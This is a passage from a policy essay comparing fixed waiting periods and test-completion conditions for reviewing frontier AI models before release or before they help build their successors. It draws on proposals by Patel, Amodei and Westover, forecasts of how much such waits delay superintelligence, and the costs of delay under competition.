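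Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, wants part of the review window to start later, at public release. His *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public, it should not trust that model to build a more powerful one. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* makes a similar proposal without the 90-day minimum.

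Public use would reveal rare faults that no evaluator could find, and outsiders would know what the most advanced models could do. But public use can't replace the review before release, because the public would then be the first to encounter faults that evaluators could have found. If a 38-day review came before release, a model would be at least 128 days old before it could help build the next one. The proposal would also create a problem with models like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. Patel accepts that companies need time to build safeguards, but under this rule a company that could not make a model safe for the public could not use it for AI research either.

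### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Under this limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

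As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic may lengthen the period later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure companies face from investors and competitors.

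The 14-day waiting period limits one kind of internal use. It does not require anyone to test the model and would not by itself prevent a public release. The company could also use the model for other work, such as safety research. Amodei treats testing as a separate requirement, but evaluators could test the model during the wait. Fourteen calendar days include ten business days, one fewer than the schedule for a minor update requires, while 60 days would comfortably cover the review of a major model.

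The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much these waits would slow development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays to an AI that fully automates AI research and to one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

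| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay to later milestones is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new generation of models. It is still much shorter than all the waits added together, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If all progress stopped for 14 days at each of six more generations, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half of that.

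All these figures depend on one model of how AI progress will speed up, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland calls the uncertainty high. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland describes as generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some waits by improving its models in small steps.

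Opinions differ on whether delays of this size are useful. Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment, partly as practice, but wants a longer period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive, but they estimate that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

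Other measures might cause longer delays. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting AI capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute would delay the fastest period of AI progress by a year. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, though the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

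### Fixed periods or finished evidence?

A fixed period is easy to check because a company either waited 20 business days or it didn't. The company also gains nothing by rushing the tests. But the number of days doesn't show how the evaluators used them. A company could give evaluators a broken connection for the first two weeks and still meet the requirement. A fixed period also requires the same wait for a small update as for a new flagship model, unless the rules define several kinds of model.

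The alternative to a fixed review window is to wait until a condition is met. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures keep up with development. The wait can then be longer if testers find something serious and shorter if they don't. The difficulty is deciding who judges whether the company has met the condition.

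In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a demanding version of this approach, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under great pressure to approve, and might favour some companies over others. They could also stop development too late, or for so long that an adversary catches up. Westover would prefer a temporary rule, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until six months after it was made.

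This is a strong objection to relying only on auditors' judgement to control the pace of AI development. It is weaker against a rule requiring evaluators to finish a stated list of tests. People often dispute whether a model is safe, but an auditor can check whether the evaluators did three rounds of elicitation, retested the final safeguards and read the transcripts a scanner had flagged. Finishing the list does not prove that the model is safe, and someone still has to decide whether its risks are acceptable. Amodei would let the government block dangerous releases through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports that power, but expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable while risk assessment methods are so immature.

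The most practical rule may be to require both a minimum period and a finished list of tests. For a major model, the minimum could be 27 business days. If the evaluators finished the list on day 20, they would have the remaining days to explore the model without a set plan. If the third round of elicitation was still raising scores on day 27, the review would continue. The minimum would discourage companies from rushing the tests, and the list would stop them from waiting for the period to end.

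Anthropic's postponement of pre-training already works roughly this way. The delay lasts at least six weeks, and the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic judges its own progress, but a rule for the whole industry would need an outside judge, and probably a deadline by which that judge must explain any further delay.

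The minimum would also need regular revision. annawang expects that longer waits will be needed as models develop problems that take more time to find, such as those that appear only in large groups of agents, on long tasks or in models with long-term memory. Better tools could shorten other steps. If evaluators published the dates of each step, a regulator could replace the assumed durations with measured ones.

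### What waiting costs

When a better model is delayed, users can keep using the old one, so they lose only the difference in value between the two. Suppose a new model is worth $20 million a day more to its users than the model it replaces. A 38-day review would then cost them $760 million. The delay would be worthwhile if the review lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.76 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but the calculation shows why a long review makes more sense for a model that might help with a biological attack than for a small update to a chatbot.

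In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the harm that much longer delays could do. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease choosing when to have a dangerous operation. Waiting avoids the immediate risk of surgery, but the chance of a fatal heart attack builds up every day. One reason to wait is that a more skilful surgeon might become available. Similarly, a review window does the most good when people use the time to improve something, for example when evaluators spend 14 days finding and repairing a fault in the model.

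Delays can also hold back defences. A model that finds software flaws could help attackers, but it could also help companies fix their systems before someone with another model breaks in. A company can reduce this harm by giving selected defenders early access while the review continues, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that public models could help people coordinate, reason better and do safety research. It also warns that a wide gap between internal and public models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less time to understand the technology. These are good reasons to begin a review early, and they count against a rule that delays public release but lets staff use the model immediately.

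Competition makes delay harder to accept. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A 38-day review takes nearly as long, but companies already spend some of that time on testing. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 22 calendar days after SecureBio first got access, so a 38-day review starting on the same date would have added 16 days. The company can also continue its research during a review that doesn't restrict internal use, so it would mainly risk losing customers. Restricting internal use would slow the research, and a rival that doesn't wait could gain a technical lead.

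*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies that incentive with an economic model. Each company gains from being first but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. In the main scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of compute they spend on capability research would lengthen this to 69 months. If only one company adopted the limit, the others would slow down only partly, and much of the reduction in risk would be lost.

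Gan's figures are illustrative, and several are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The model concerns the pace of research, not the length of a safety review, but it still supports making a waiting period compulsory for every company. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

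An American rule would not bind Chinese companies, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it would still slow them, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. Westover also thinks that the American lead of several months is larger than it looks, because much of China's progress depends on American progress. If they are right, a review of five or six weeks would use up only part of that lead, and Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from the newest American models. This protection would weaken if Chinese companies relied more on their own research.
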